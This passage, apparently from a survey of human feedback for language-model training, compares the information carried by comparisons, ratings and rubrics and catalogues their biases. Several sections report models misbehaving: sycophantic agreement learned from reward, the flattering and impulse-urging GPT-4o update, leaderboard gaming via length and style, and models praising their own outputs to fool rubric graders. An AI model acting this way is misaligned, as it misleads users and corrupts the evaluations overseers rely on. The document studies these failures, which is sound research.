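The solution is p = 0.84. The entropy of an 84/16 split is 0.64 bit, so the choice carries 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 bit, about a third of the 1-bit maximum.

This calculation assumes that one output is really better, that either was equally likely to be the better one, and that annotators err independently and at the same rate on every pair. The assumption of an equal error rate is doubtful. Suppose that 46% of pairs are so obvious that nobody gets them wrong, and that annotators guess at random on the rest. They would again agree 73% of the time, but the average information would be 0.46 bit.

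Some evidence suggests that pairs do differ in this way. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators compared each pair and explained their choices. The text of the two outputs predicted about 10% of the variation in how much annotators disagreed. If every pair had the same error rate, the text would predict none of this variation. The figure was 10% for prompts in various languages but under 1% for general prompts.

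Under the original assumptions, a second annotator's judgement of the same pair adds only about 0.2 bit because it often repeats the first, while a judgement of a new pair adds 0.36 bit. This supports having one annotator judge most comparisons, as was done for InstructGPT, at least when a developer wants the most information from a fixed number of judgements and doesn't need to measure agreement between annotators.

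Disagreement over values should be treated separately from mistakes. Suppose that 84% of annotators firmly want detailed answers and 16% firmly want short ones. Two annotators drawn at random would again agree 73% of the time, even though nobody has made a mistake. Each choice shows exactly what that annotator prefers, and is noisy only as a measure of what the majority prefers. Collecting more opinions averages out mistakes, but about 16% of annotators would still want short answers.

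### Rare violations carry little information per verdict

The ceiling of 23 bits for Sparrow's rules assumes that the model breaks each rule half the time. A decent model breaks most rules only rarely, and a verdict that is almost always the same carries little information. The table shows the average information in a verdict on one rule, first from an annotator who is always right and then from one who is right 95% of the time. The last column gives the share of the second annotator's reported violations that are real.

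| Outputs that break the rule | Bits, no errors | Bits, 95% accuracy | Reported violations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 16% |
| 8% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 62% |
| 41% | 0.98 | 0.69 | 93% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 95% |

If each rule is broken 1% of the time, a perfect annotator's verdicts on all 23 rules carry at most 1.9 bits in total, less than a rating from 1 to 7 can carry. Most of that information comes from the violations. Finding one yields 6.6 bits, while a verdict of "follows the rule" yields about 0.01.

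Annotator errors make rare violations even harder to learn from. If 1,000 outputs include ten violations, an annotator who is right 95% of the time finds nine or ten of them but also wrongly reports about 50 compliant outputs. Most of the violation labels used to train a classifier would then be wrong.

This is why DeepMind asked annotators to try to make Sparrow break its rules. Their probing produced violation rates of 8% to 41%, so each verdict carried several times as much information as it would have at a natural rate of 1%.

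### Overlapping answers

The information in a questionnaire is also usually less than the sum of its parts. For two questions, the total is

H(first and second) = H(first) + H(second, given the first)

If the first answer helps to predict the second, the last term shrinks. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.943. Two yes/no questions with that correlation, each answered "yes" half the time, would get the same answer 97% of the time. The second would then add only 0.19 bit to the first, instead of a full bit. A form may therefore gain almost no information from a tenth question about quality, but nearly the full entropy of a question on a new subject, such as whether the output gives a source.

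What the developer's model can already predict matters in the same way. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, define the information gain from a comparison as

gain = H(choice, under the current model) − H(choice, under the ideal model)

The second term is the uncertainty that would remain even with perfect training. Suppose the ideal model gives the long ibuprofen answer a 73% chance of winning. The gain is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bit if the current model puts that chance at 50%, and zero if it already puts it at 73%.

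Yu and colleagues used this measure to choose among three kinds of feedback: a written critique, a rewritten answer and a choice between two answers. They turned each into a comparison so that they could apply the same formula. On 500 test problems, critiques did slightly better where the model was most certain of its answer, rewrites did best in the middle, and choices did best where it was least certain. Assigning feedback by this pattern produced a better model than using choices alone (GPT-4 gave them average scores of 4.16 and 3.78). But GPT-3.5 supplied all the feedback, so the pattern may not hold for feedback from people.

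### Order and size

Bits measure the amount of information but not its kind. A million comparisons can contain a million bits and still not show whether any of the outputs is acceptable. Comparisons and rankings are ordinal, which means they give the order of the outputs but not how far apart they are. Cardinal feedback also records the size of the differences. Ordinary ratings fall somewhere between the two, because the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 6 to 7.

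Scores can be less informative than comparisons, because people often score less accurately than they compare. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) found this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, which tested the argument that scores must be at least as good. The argument is that anyone with two scores can work out which is higher, and this conversion can't create information, according to the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. That holds only if the scores are as accurate as direct comparisons.

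The researchers gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to compare pairs of items or to give each item a number. They converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. The table uses figures from a later version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed.

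| Task | Direct comparisons | Scores converted to comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% |
| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% |
| Quality of an advertising line | 44% | 42% |

If errors are equally likely in both directions, directly comparing two circles gives 0.67 bits of information about which is larger, while scoring each circle gives 0.34 bits. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one.

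The last row is the most relevant to language models because it involves judging the quality of a text, and there comparisons were no better than scores. The figures also changed between the two versions. The error rate for scored distances was 46% in the 2014 version and 20% in the other, so comparing looked far better in 2014. The experiments show that scores don't always contain more usable information, but not that comparisons are better for judging prose.

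### How many judgements a developer needs

Each score might be less accurate than a comparison and yet more useful, because it contains more detail. Shah and colleagues therefore asked how fast the error falls as judgements accumulate. If n scores are spread evenly over d items, and a single score has noise with standard deviation σ, the average squared error per item is

σ² × d / n

The error for comparisons provably follows the same pattern, with a different σ and an extra constant that depends on the noise and on how widely the items differ in quality. Doubling the number of judgements halves the squared error with either method, so which method is better depends on the noise, not on the number of items or judgements. The better method for ten items and 500 judgements is also better for a thousand items and 50,000 judgements.

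The theorem doesn't specify how low the noise in comparisons has to be. By the formulas in the 2014 version, the upper bound on the error for comparisons is always at least 400,000 times the lower bound. Real performance is much less uncertain than that, since simulations would have revealed such a wide range of outcomes, but the constants don't help in choosing a method. The researchers recommend collecting a small sample of each kind of judgement on items with known answers and measuring the noise.

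They also tested this on their own data by estimating the true values from the answers of five workers at a time. For city distances, where comparisons had been more accurate, the average squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where the noise was similar, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.36 with comparisons and 0.35 with scores. Comparisons recovered the correct order better in all three tasks.

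Asking people to pick the best of several items, rather than the better of two, doesn't change the pattern. According to Shah and colleagues, the number of options affects only the constant, as long as it stays small. Zhu and colleagues reached a similar result for rankings of language model outputs. If the true score is a weighted sum of d known features of an output, the error of the fitted weights is at most

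C × √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of rankings, C is a constant, and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. The bound is on the error itself, not its square, so halving the error takes four times as many rankings.

The bound only covers differences between outputs like those annotators compared. A system that picks the highest-scoring output may pick one unlike these, whose score is much too high. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which such a system stays clearly worse than the best possible one, however many comparisons it has. They avoid the problem by lowering the scores of outputs unlike those in the data. The usual penalty for differing from the starting model has a similar effect.

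### The case for cardinal feedback

These results assume that enough comparisons will show how large the differences between items are, because people make more mistakes when two items are close. According to two papers from 2025, developers cannot rely on this.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) considers a developer who must choose between two trained models. Suppose model A no longer gives the false assurance about ibuprofen and food, while model B writes slightly more elegant answers to two other prompts. B wins two comparisons out of three. If removing the false assurance is worth $10 to the developer and each improvement in style is worth $0.20, A is better by $9.60. Another developer, who cares mainly about style, would record the same three comparisons and prefer B. The two developers provide identical data, so no training method can choose correctly for both,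 even with more comparisons of the same kind.

The proof assumes that the developer has consistent preferences between whole models and that a model's value is the sum of the values of its answers to each prompt. It concerns one developer's priorities, so the difficulty would exist even if all annotators agreed.

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse output with the better one. The reward model then minimises

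loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

where w is the stated payment. They prove that with enough accurate payments this always leads to the best available model. They collected over 25,000 such judgements from five annotators, who reported that naming a price made each judgement 6 to 10% slower. Nobody actually paid, and the annotators' prices have to stand in for the developer's priorities, on which the proof depends.

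Their experiments give the idea moderate support. In the most direct one, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. With simulated judgements, payments raised the average reward by 50%, but the simulation supplied the exact size of every difference.

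After full training on real judgements, the two models picked the preferred output almost equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). As the theory predicts, the payment-trained model did better when the researchers weighted each case by its price (56.7% against 52.8%) and worse on style (55.6% against 66.7%). On Arena-Hard, it won 5.9% of the time, against 3.8% for the other model. That is roughly ten more wins in 500 questions, which could easily be chance.

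Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a stronger conclusion with a different argument. They treat a trained model as a collection of strategies, and further training as learning when to use each one. A model can't always tell in advance which strategy a prompt needs. Suppose it can't distinguish between three maths problems. A quick method scores 10, 10 and 0 on them, while a careful method that checks its own work scores 9 on each. The quick method wins two of the three comparisons, but the careful one has the higher total, 27 against 20. Zhao and colleagues argue that comparisons will therefore tend to suppress checking and backtracking, which lower scores slightly on easy problems but prevent failures on hard ones.

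Even unlimited, error-free comparisons can provably leave the model worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. This worst-case result shows that some set of priorities will cause such a shortfall for any method based on comparisons alone, but it doesn't show that ordinary priorities do.

One reply to both arguments is that people's errors provide information about the size of the gap between two outputs. The Bradley-Terry model infers that size from how often the better output wins, and if nobody erred, the better output would always win, however large or small the gap. Zhao and colleagues discuss earlier work that makes this reply, and answer that their result still holds under one version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the scores enter linearly.

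Whitfill and Slocum raise a more basic objection, which is that win rates measure how easy a difference is to see, and this is only loosely related to how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. Both win rates would be close to 100%, although the second difference matters far more.

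They also point out that the payments don't follow the bell-shaped logistic curve they think Bradley-Terry implies. This argument is weaker, because Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic curve for the noise in repeated choices between the same two outputs, not for the sizes of differences across a dataset.

A developer can also supply the missing sizes without asking annotators, by giving medical comparisons more weight in training or by adding a strict rule against false medical claims. Zhao and colleagues accept a version of this, noting that annotators could be told not to penalise backtracking. But this approach works only for priorities the developer has thought of beforehand. The impossibility results are convincing about comparisons used alone, so they support combining methods as much as they support asking annotators for sizes.

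### Which sentence earned the verdict

Most judgements also don't show which part of an output caused them. Researchers call working this out credit assignment. If an annotator prefers the long ibuprofen answer, reinforcement learning makes the whole answer more likely, including the false sentence about food. The training algorithm can separate that sentence's effect from the rest only after many other answers, some with the sentence and some without.

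As a rough calculation, suppose that each answer has 20 sentences, that each sentence's contribution to the total score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the false sentence lowers the score by 0.5. The other 19 sentences then give the total a standard deviation of about 2.2. To detect the false sentence's effect at two standard errors, the algorithm needs about 150 answers that contain it and 150 that don't. An annotator who highlights the sentence, as in the fine-grained feedback described in "Answering questions about an output", identifies it in a single answer. Pointing to one sentence out of 20 carries up to 4.3 bits.

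A verdict on a rule, such as "presents an unsupported medical claim as fact", shows the developer what kind of fault the output has but not where it is. Faults are harder to find in longer outputs. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* notes that for AI agents, which may take many actions before they finish a task, developers can give feedback on individual tool calls or intermediate goals instead of only on the result.

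### Information recorded and information used

Reward models are often trained on much less information than annotators record. On InstructGPT's first screen, the rating and eleven labels could hold up to 13.8 bits per output, or 124 bits for a prompt with nine outputs. The reward model's loss used only the ranking, which could hold at most 18.5 bits. WebGPT's developers also left most of the annotators' answers out of the training signal, and found no significant gain when they tried adding them.

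The same happens to automatic judgements. Tang and Feng point out that many academic studies use a reward model to score several outputs per prompt, then train only on the best and the worst. With five outputs, this reduces a ranking carrying up to 6.9 bits to a single comparison.

Whether the discarded information would have helped depends on what the developer wants to predict. In its analysis of HelpSteer3, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* used one annotator's judgement to predict the majority's choice. The annotator's own choice provided most of the available information, and the strength of the preference and the written comments added little. This is partly because one choice is naturally the best guide to another. When the paper instead predicted how strongly the annotator preferred the winner, the comments added 0.89 bits of information beyond the choice itself.

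## Systematic errors in each kind of judgement

An annotator who clicks the wrong button adds random error, and the next slip is as likely to favour the other output. A bias favours the same side every time. If each judgement has a bias b and random noise with standard deviation σ, the average of n independent judgements has an expected squared error of

b² + σ² / n

Collecting more judgements reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose the two ibuprofen answers are equally good, but 60% of annotators pick the long one because it looks more thorough. Its share of the choices will usually fall between 50% and 70% with 100 annotators, and between 59% and 61% with 10,000, even though equally good answers should each get about 50%.

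Training can enlarge a bias because it searches for outputs with high scores. Suppose quality and length vary independently among a model's outputs, both on a bell curve, and an extra standard deviation of length raises the reward model's score half as much as an extra standard deviation of quality. On average, the higher-scoring of two outputs is then 0.25 standard deviations longer than usual, while the highest-scoring of 100 is 1.1 standard deviations longer. That output is also much better than usual, so a developer could easily overlook the bias.

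AlpacaEval had a similar problem. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the test's designers randomised the order in which the judge saw the two answers but didn't control for length or style, because people had shown similar biases on the same data. Once developers began to use the test as a public leaderboard, AI systems could raise their scores a lot by exploiting those biases.

### Longer answers

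For Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of a chat application chose between two answers in their own conversations, without knowing which models had written them. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also favoured richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take the wait as a sign of deeper thought.

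These figures come from ordinary use, so they don't show that people voted for longer answers because of length alone. Longer answers may contain more of what people want, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that users sometimes explicitly ask for detail. Separating the effect of length from that of content requires an experiment that deliberately changes length, as *JudgmentBench* (2026) did; *Peering Through Preferences* found no length effect in its own data (see "Experiments that compare the methods or turn one into another").

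The usual remedy is to add length to the Bradley-Terry formula. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did this for a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(q(A) − q(B) + γ × [length(A) − length(B)] / [length(A) + length(B)])

Here q is the score of the model that wrote the answer, and γ measures how strongly voters favour length. Dividing by the total length means a 20-token gap counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. Li and colleagues added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered far more than any of them. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In Scale AI's 2025 ranking, correcting for length alone moved Gemini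 2.5 Pro from first to fourth.

A developer could fit the same term when training a reward model and leave it out when scoring new outputs, but this correction also removes credit for anything that tends to come with length, including useful explanation. It can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models whose developers had chosen the training data to remove a bias towards long answers, and found that these models could score short wrong answers above correct ones. Such a model might score a one-line reply that wrongly calls ibuprofen perfectly safe with lisinopril above an accurate, longer reply.

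Replacing human annotators with a language model probably makes the bias towards longer outputs worse. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of outputs in seven languages, and twelve language models judged the same pairs. Ten of the twelve models favoured the longer output more often than the annotators did.

### Cheerful and confident tone

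Arena, the organisation behind the voting website, used a language model to sort the site's answers by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more often than not, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them. As with length, the votes don't show whether the tone itself made the difference.

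The most informative experiment on confidence, reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), used ratings and yes/no questions instead of choices. The researchers added hidden instructions to the prompts of several models that told the models to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. One group of annotators rated the outputs from 1 to 5, and another answered yes/no questions about particular errors, including factual ones. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

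Annotators missed factual errors, especially in assertive outputs. They reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be false. One weakness is that the researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the outputs. Still, the result suggests that asking annotators directly about accuracy doesn't stop a confident tone from misleading them. The assurance about ibuprofen and food is the kind of claim they would accept.

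The same problem was worse in overall ratings. The correlation between an output's assertiveness and its quality rating was 0.68, although this may be partly because good answers sound more confident. In a separate analysis of ordinary outputs, refusals lowered the overall rating far more than factual errors did. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, the model in the study known to have had extensive training on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

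### Agreement with the user

If the user had added, "I've heard it's fine as long as I take it with food," the long answer's error would confirm the user's belief. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways like this.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines whether human choices encourage sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared the two outputs in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the annotator's choice from a weighted sum of these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

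Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which output won, though not always the best. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an output more likely to win, so annotators rewarded both truthfulness and agreement with the user, which causes problems when the two conflict.

To test that conflict directly, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions. They paired a correction that explained the mistake with a persuasive answer that agreed with it, and showed each pair to five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up, and the agreeable answers were unusually convincing because a reward model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The experiment shows that people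 can mistake persuasive falsehoods for good answers, but it doesn't test whether they like being told they are right, because the crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves.

The reward model for Claude 2, which was trained partly on human comparisons, showed the same error. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeable answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the agreeable answer above a correction without explanation 95% of the time. The researchers then had a model write 4,096 answers to each prompt that were meant to be sycophantic, though a few were truthful anyway. For the hardest misconceptions, the answer the reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a scorer that always ranks truthful answers first. The reward model therefore ranked a sycophantic answer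 above an available truthful one on roughly half of these misconceptions. Adding a request for truthfulness to the reward model's input improved its selections without any new human data.

A more recent paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), gives a milder picture of human choices. It argues that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. A grader placed outputs on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of three human labels on 92% of 299 test examples. The "gap" in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred output was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

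| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred output more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred output less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

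Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human choices don't generally favour flattery, and that much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate. The averages support this, but the last row shows that voters on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement with users who were wrong about a moral question or a relationship. Those voters were judging answers to their own messages. Annotators for Community Alignment, who were recruited in five countries to study differences in values, leaned slightly against agreement in these cases. The researchers suggest recruiting more representative annotators, and checking and reweighting the data for each kind of claim before training. They didn't train models on the three datasets, so they can't say how much sycophancy a gap of a given size would produce.

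### The order of the two outputs

Order effects are easy to demonstrate in graders. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer it was shown on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance.

Evidence that order affects people's judgements is weaker. Excluding ties, the annotators in PRIMEAPE preferred the output labelled A in 58% to 64% of judgements on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and overall quality. That could be an order effect, but the outputs labelled A may also have been better on average. Mikhailov and colleagues reversed the order for their graders but not for the annotators. Showing each pair in one order to some annotators and in the reverse order to others would measure the effect more cleanly.

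Developers can correct for order in the same way as for length. *DIAL* (2026) describes adding a term for display order to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + δ × d)

where d is 1 if A appears first and −1 if it appears second. If the first of two equally good answers wins 61% of the time, δ is 0.45. Suppose the long ibuprofen answer leads by 1.0 in score. It then wins 81% of comparisons when it comes first and 63% when it comes second.

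Showing each order half the time gives the output an average win rate of 72%, almost the same as the 73% it would have without any order effect. Randomising the order therefore turns the bias into harmless noise and takes no extra effort. Developers can't randomise length or tone in the same way, because they are part of the output itself.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

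Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumb rates one output on its own, so it counts here as an answer to a very simple question, "Did you like this?" The episode is therefore evidence about ratings from users, not about rankings from paid annotators. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, but it didn't publish a test of that data alone.

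OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may like an answer when rating it but regret following it a month later, and the rating cannot record that regret. Asking users a more specific question might not have helped either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

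Comparisons didn't prevent the release. Before launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because these users seemed to like it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI has since added such tests and says that problems with behaviour can now block a launch.

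### The halo effect

In HelpSteer2, annotators' scores for helpfulness and correctness were very similar. One general impression may have influenced both scores, or helpful answers may really be correct more often. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need outputs that differ on one quality and are equal on another.

Hosking and colleagues found such a case while checking that annotators were paying attention. They sometimes showed annotators an output that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly rated these outputs poorly for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in them. Neither should depend on the prompt, and the instructions had told annotators to judge facts regardless of what the user had asked.

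The halo effect didn't extend to repetition, refusals or formatting faults, which annotators reported no more often in the misplaced outputs than in the others. These faults are easy to see, but checking facts takes effort, and annotators may rely on a general impression instead. Hosking and colleagues recommend precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of annotators. A developer can also give different questions to different people. The researchers collected overall ratings and error reports from separate groups, so that one person's impression couldn't affect both.

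Although PRIMEAPE's annotators were trained and had to justify each answer in writing, they preferred different outputs on different specific criteria in only 10.2% of pairs. This is consistent with a halo effect, but most answers were ties, which cannot conflict with a preference on another criterion. Annotators recorded a tie in 94.6% of safety judgements and 72.4% of truthfulness judgements.

### Strict annotators, generous annotators and leading questions

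People also use the same scale differently. A simple model of a rating is

rating = a + b × quality + noise

where a is higher for generous annotators and b is larger for those who use more of the scale. Suppose a strict annotator, whose ratings average 3.5, gives the short ibuprofen answer a 5, while a generous one, whose ratings average 5.5, gives the long answer a 6. The raw numbers favour the long answer. Measured from each annotator's own average, the short answer scores +1.5 and the long one +0.5.

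This correction assumes that both annotators see outputs of similar quality. If the developer assigns outputs at random, differences in strictness add mostly noise. But if pharmacists rate all the medical outputs and mark more strictly than everyone else, the reward model will learn to score medical outputs lower. Asking one person to compare two outputs removes the problem for that pair, because the comparison depends only on which output the annotator thinks is better.

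The annotators in PRIMEAPE seem to have used the "tie" option very differently from one another. They called the two outputs equally natural in 2.5% of judgements in Hindi and 95.1% in French. For truthfulness, ties ranged from 28.0% in Yoruba to 98.8% in Spanish. Part of the difference is probably real, since the quality of model outputs may vary more in some languages than in others. But the prompts were translations of the same 20 instructions, and only 15 annotators covered seven languages, so the habits of one or two people could account for much of the difference.

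Examiners who mark school essays also differ in severity, but we can't use their results to estimate how much raters of model outputs differ, because the texts, instructions and training are different.

The wording of a question can also introduce bias. "Does evidence support the medical claims?" is easy to answer with a quick yes. Asking "Which claim in this answer has the weakest support?" makes the annotator look for one and would be more likely to expose the assurance about food, but it could also make a faultless answer look suspicious. Hosking and colleagues confirmed a priming effect among their annotators, whose judgements were influenced by what they had just seen, but there is little evidence about how much particular wordings affect judgements of model outputs.

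There is more evidence for graders. Mikhailov and colleagues cite work in which a grader that judged all the criteria together gave different scores when their order changed. In their own tests, asking about five criteria separately instead of together made little difference on average. But when they also asked for written reasons, every grader agreed less with the human annotators if the questions were separate. A developer can randomise the order of the questions, as with the order of outputs, and try two wordings on a small sample before choosing one.

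### Requirements nobody wrote down

Annotators who compare outputs can reward a good quality that nobody anticipated. A rule or rubric can't do so. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One output adds a true but irrelevant remark about solubility, and another adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Both get full marks, although Rezaei and colleagues consider the second output better. (A chemist might object that sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, which would call for yet another criterion.)

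They express the problem as a sum. Suppose the true value of an output is

value = (weighted sum of written criteria) + (weighted sum of unwritten criteria)

Training on the rubric follows only the criteria written in it. The resulting error in the direction of each training step is at most a constant times the total size of the weights on the criteria left out. A developer can't tell from this bound how large those weights are, but adding a correct, heavily weighted criterion reduces the worst possible error more than adding several trivial ones.

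For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist might want the model to ask whether the user also takes a diuretic, since the three medicines together are particularly hard on the kidneys. Neither of the two rules in the first section mentions this, so an output that includes the question would get the same verdict as one that doesn't. A pharmacist comparing the two outputs could choose the one that includes it.

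Rezaei and colleagues use comparisons to fill such gaps. During training, a language model compares outputs from the model being trained with outputs from an earlier version, and writes new criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover (see "Experiments that compare the methods or turn one into another").

### Different readings of one rule

Annotators can disagree about a rule even after training and comprehension checks. Glaese and colleagues say that some of Sparrow's requirements were ambiguous, and that annotators often lacked the knowledge to judge whether evidence supported a statement. Annotators agreed more when applying specific rules than a general one (discussed in "Judging outputs against written rules"), but some disagreement remained.

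A rule might require any answer about combining medicines to send the user to a pharmacist or doctor. If an output ends with "check with someone if you're worried", some annotators will accept it and others won't, and a classifier trained on their verdicts will learn a probability somewhere in between. A grader is likely to apply the rule the same way every time. If it is too lenient, thousands of outputs will get the same wrong verdict, and repeated checks won't reveal the error because they will all agree.

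Bhattacharjee and colleagues handled difficult cases by collecting precedents, roughly as a court does. They wrote 126 examples with the correct verdicts, put 27 in the grader's instructions and kept 99 for testing. The grader matched the experts' verdicts on 92.9% of the test examples. New kinds of output will raise new questions of interpretation, so someone has to keep adding examples.

### Outputs that meet the criteria without being better

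A model trained on a rubric may find ways to score well that the rubric's author never intended. Rezaei and colleagues cite a case in which models learned to praise their own outputs. A model might write that its answer contained the most relevant advice, and the grader would often accept this as evidence of relevance. A person would probably dismiss such a claim on first reading, but the grader scores each output without access to earlier ones, so it cannot detect that the claim keeps recurring.

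Rubrics don't remove the advantage of length either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models judged medical answers by ranking them and by scoring them with a rubric. In one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking and 0.59 points in the rubric score. Some of this may be deserved, because a longer answer can satisfy more criteria. But it can also encourage models to mention every possible warning, since any of them might earn a point.

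Sometimes the criteria themselves reward a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The rubric for supportiveness favoured outputs that validated the user's views, and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 20 such rubrics, and separately with 20 that favoured the opposite of each value, and measured how often the trained models wrongly agreed with users.

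| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement with the value rubrics, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The gap grew throughout training, as one would expect of a bias in the reward. At the end it was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of an ordinary rubric, because the other half of the models had trained on the opposite value. The value rubrics raised inappropriate agreement to only 39.9%, from 37.9% with a neutral grader. The researchers had also picked values that were likely to cause sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, some rubrics increased it and others reduced it.

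Fixing this takes less work than retraining annotators. Someone can read the rubric before training, check how a flattering response would score, and add a criterion such as "corrects the user's mistake about food".

### Sparrow's stereotypes across many answers

Annotators and the classifier applied Sparrow's rule against stereotypes to one conversation at a time, so they couldn't catch a pattern across many. A statement that women make poor scientists would clearly break the rule. But if Sparrow rarely mentioned women when users asked about notable scientists, each answer could still follow the rule.

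Glaese and colleagues looked for such patterns with tests built around stereotypes. In one test, BBQ, the model answers questions about descriptions of people from different groups. Some questions are ambiguous because the description doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say that it doesn't know. The researchers scored bias from −1, if every answer contradicted the stereotype, to 1, if every answer reinforced it. For ambiguous questions, they adjusted the score to credit the model for saying it didn't know.

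Reinforcement learning raised Sparrow's average bias on the ambiguous questions from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. On Winogender, which tests whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about occupations, bias rose from 0.06 to 0.10. On the harder part of Winobias, a similar test, the model was about 36 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted a stereotype, both before and after training.

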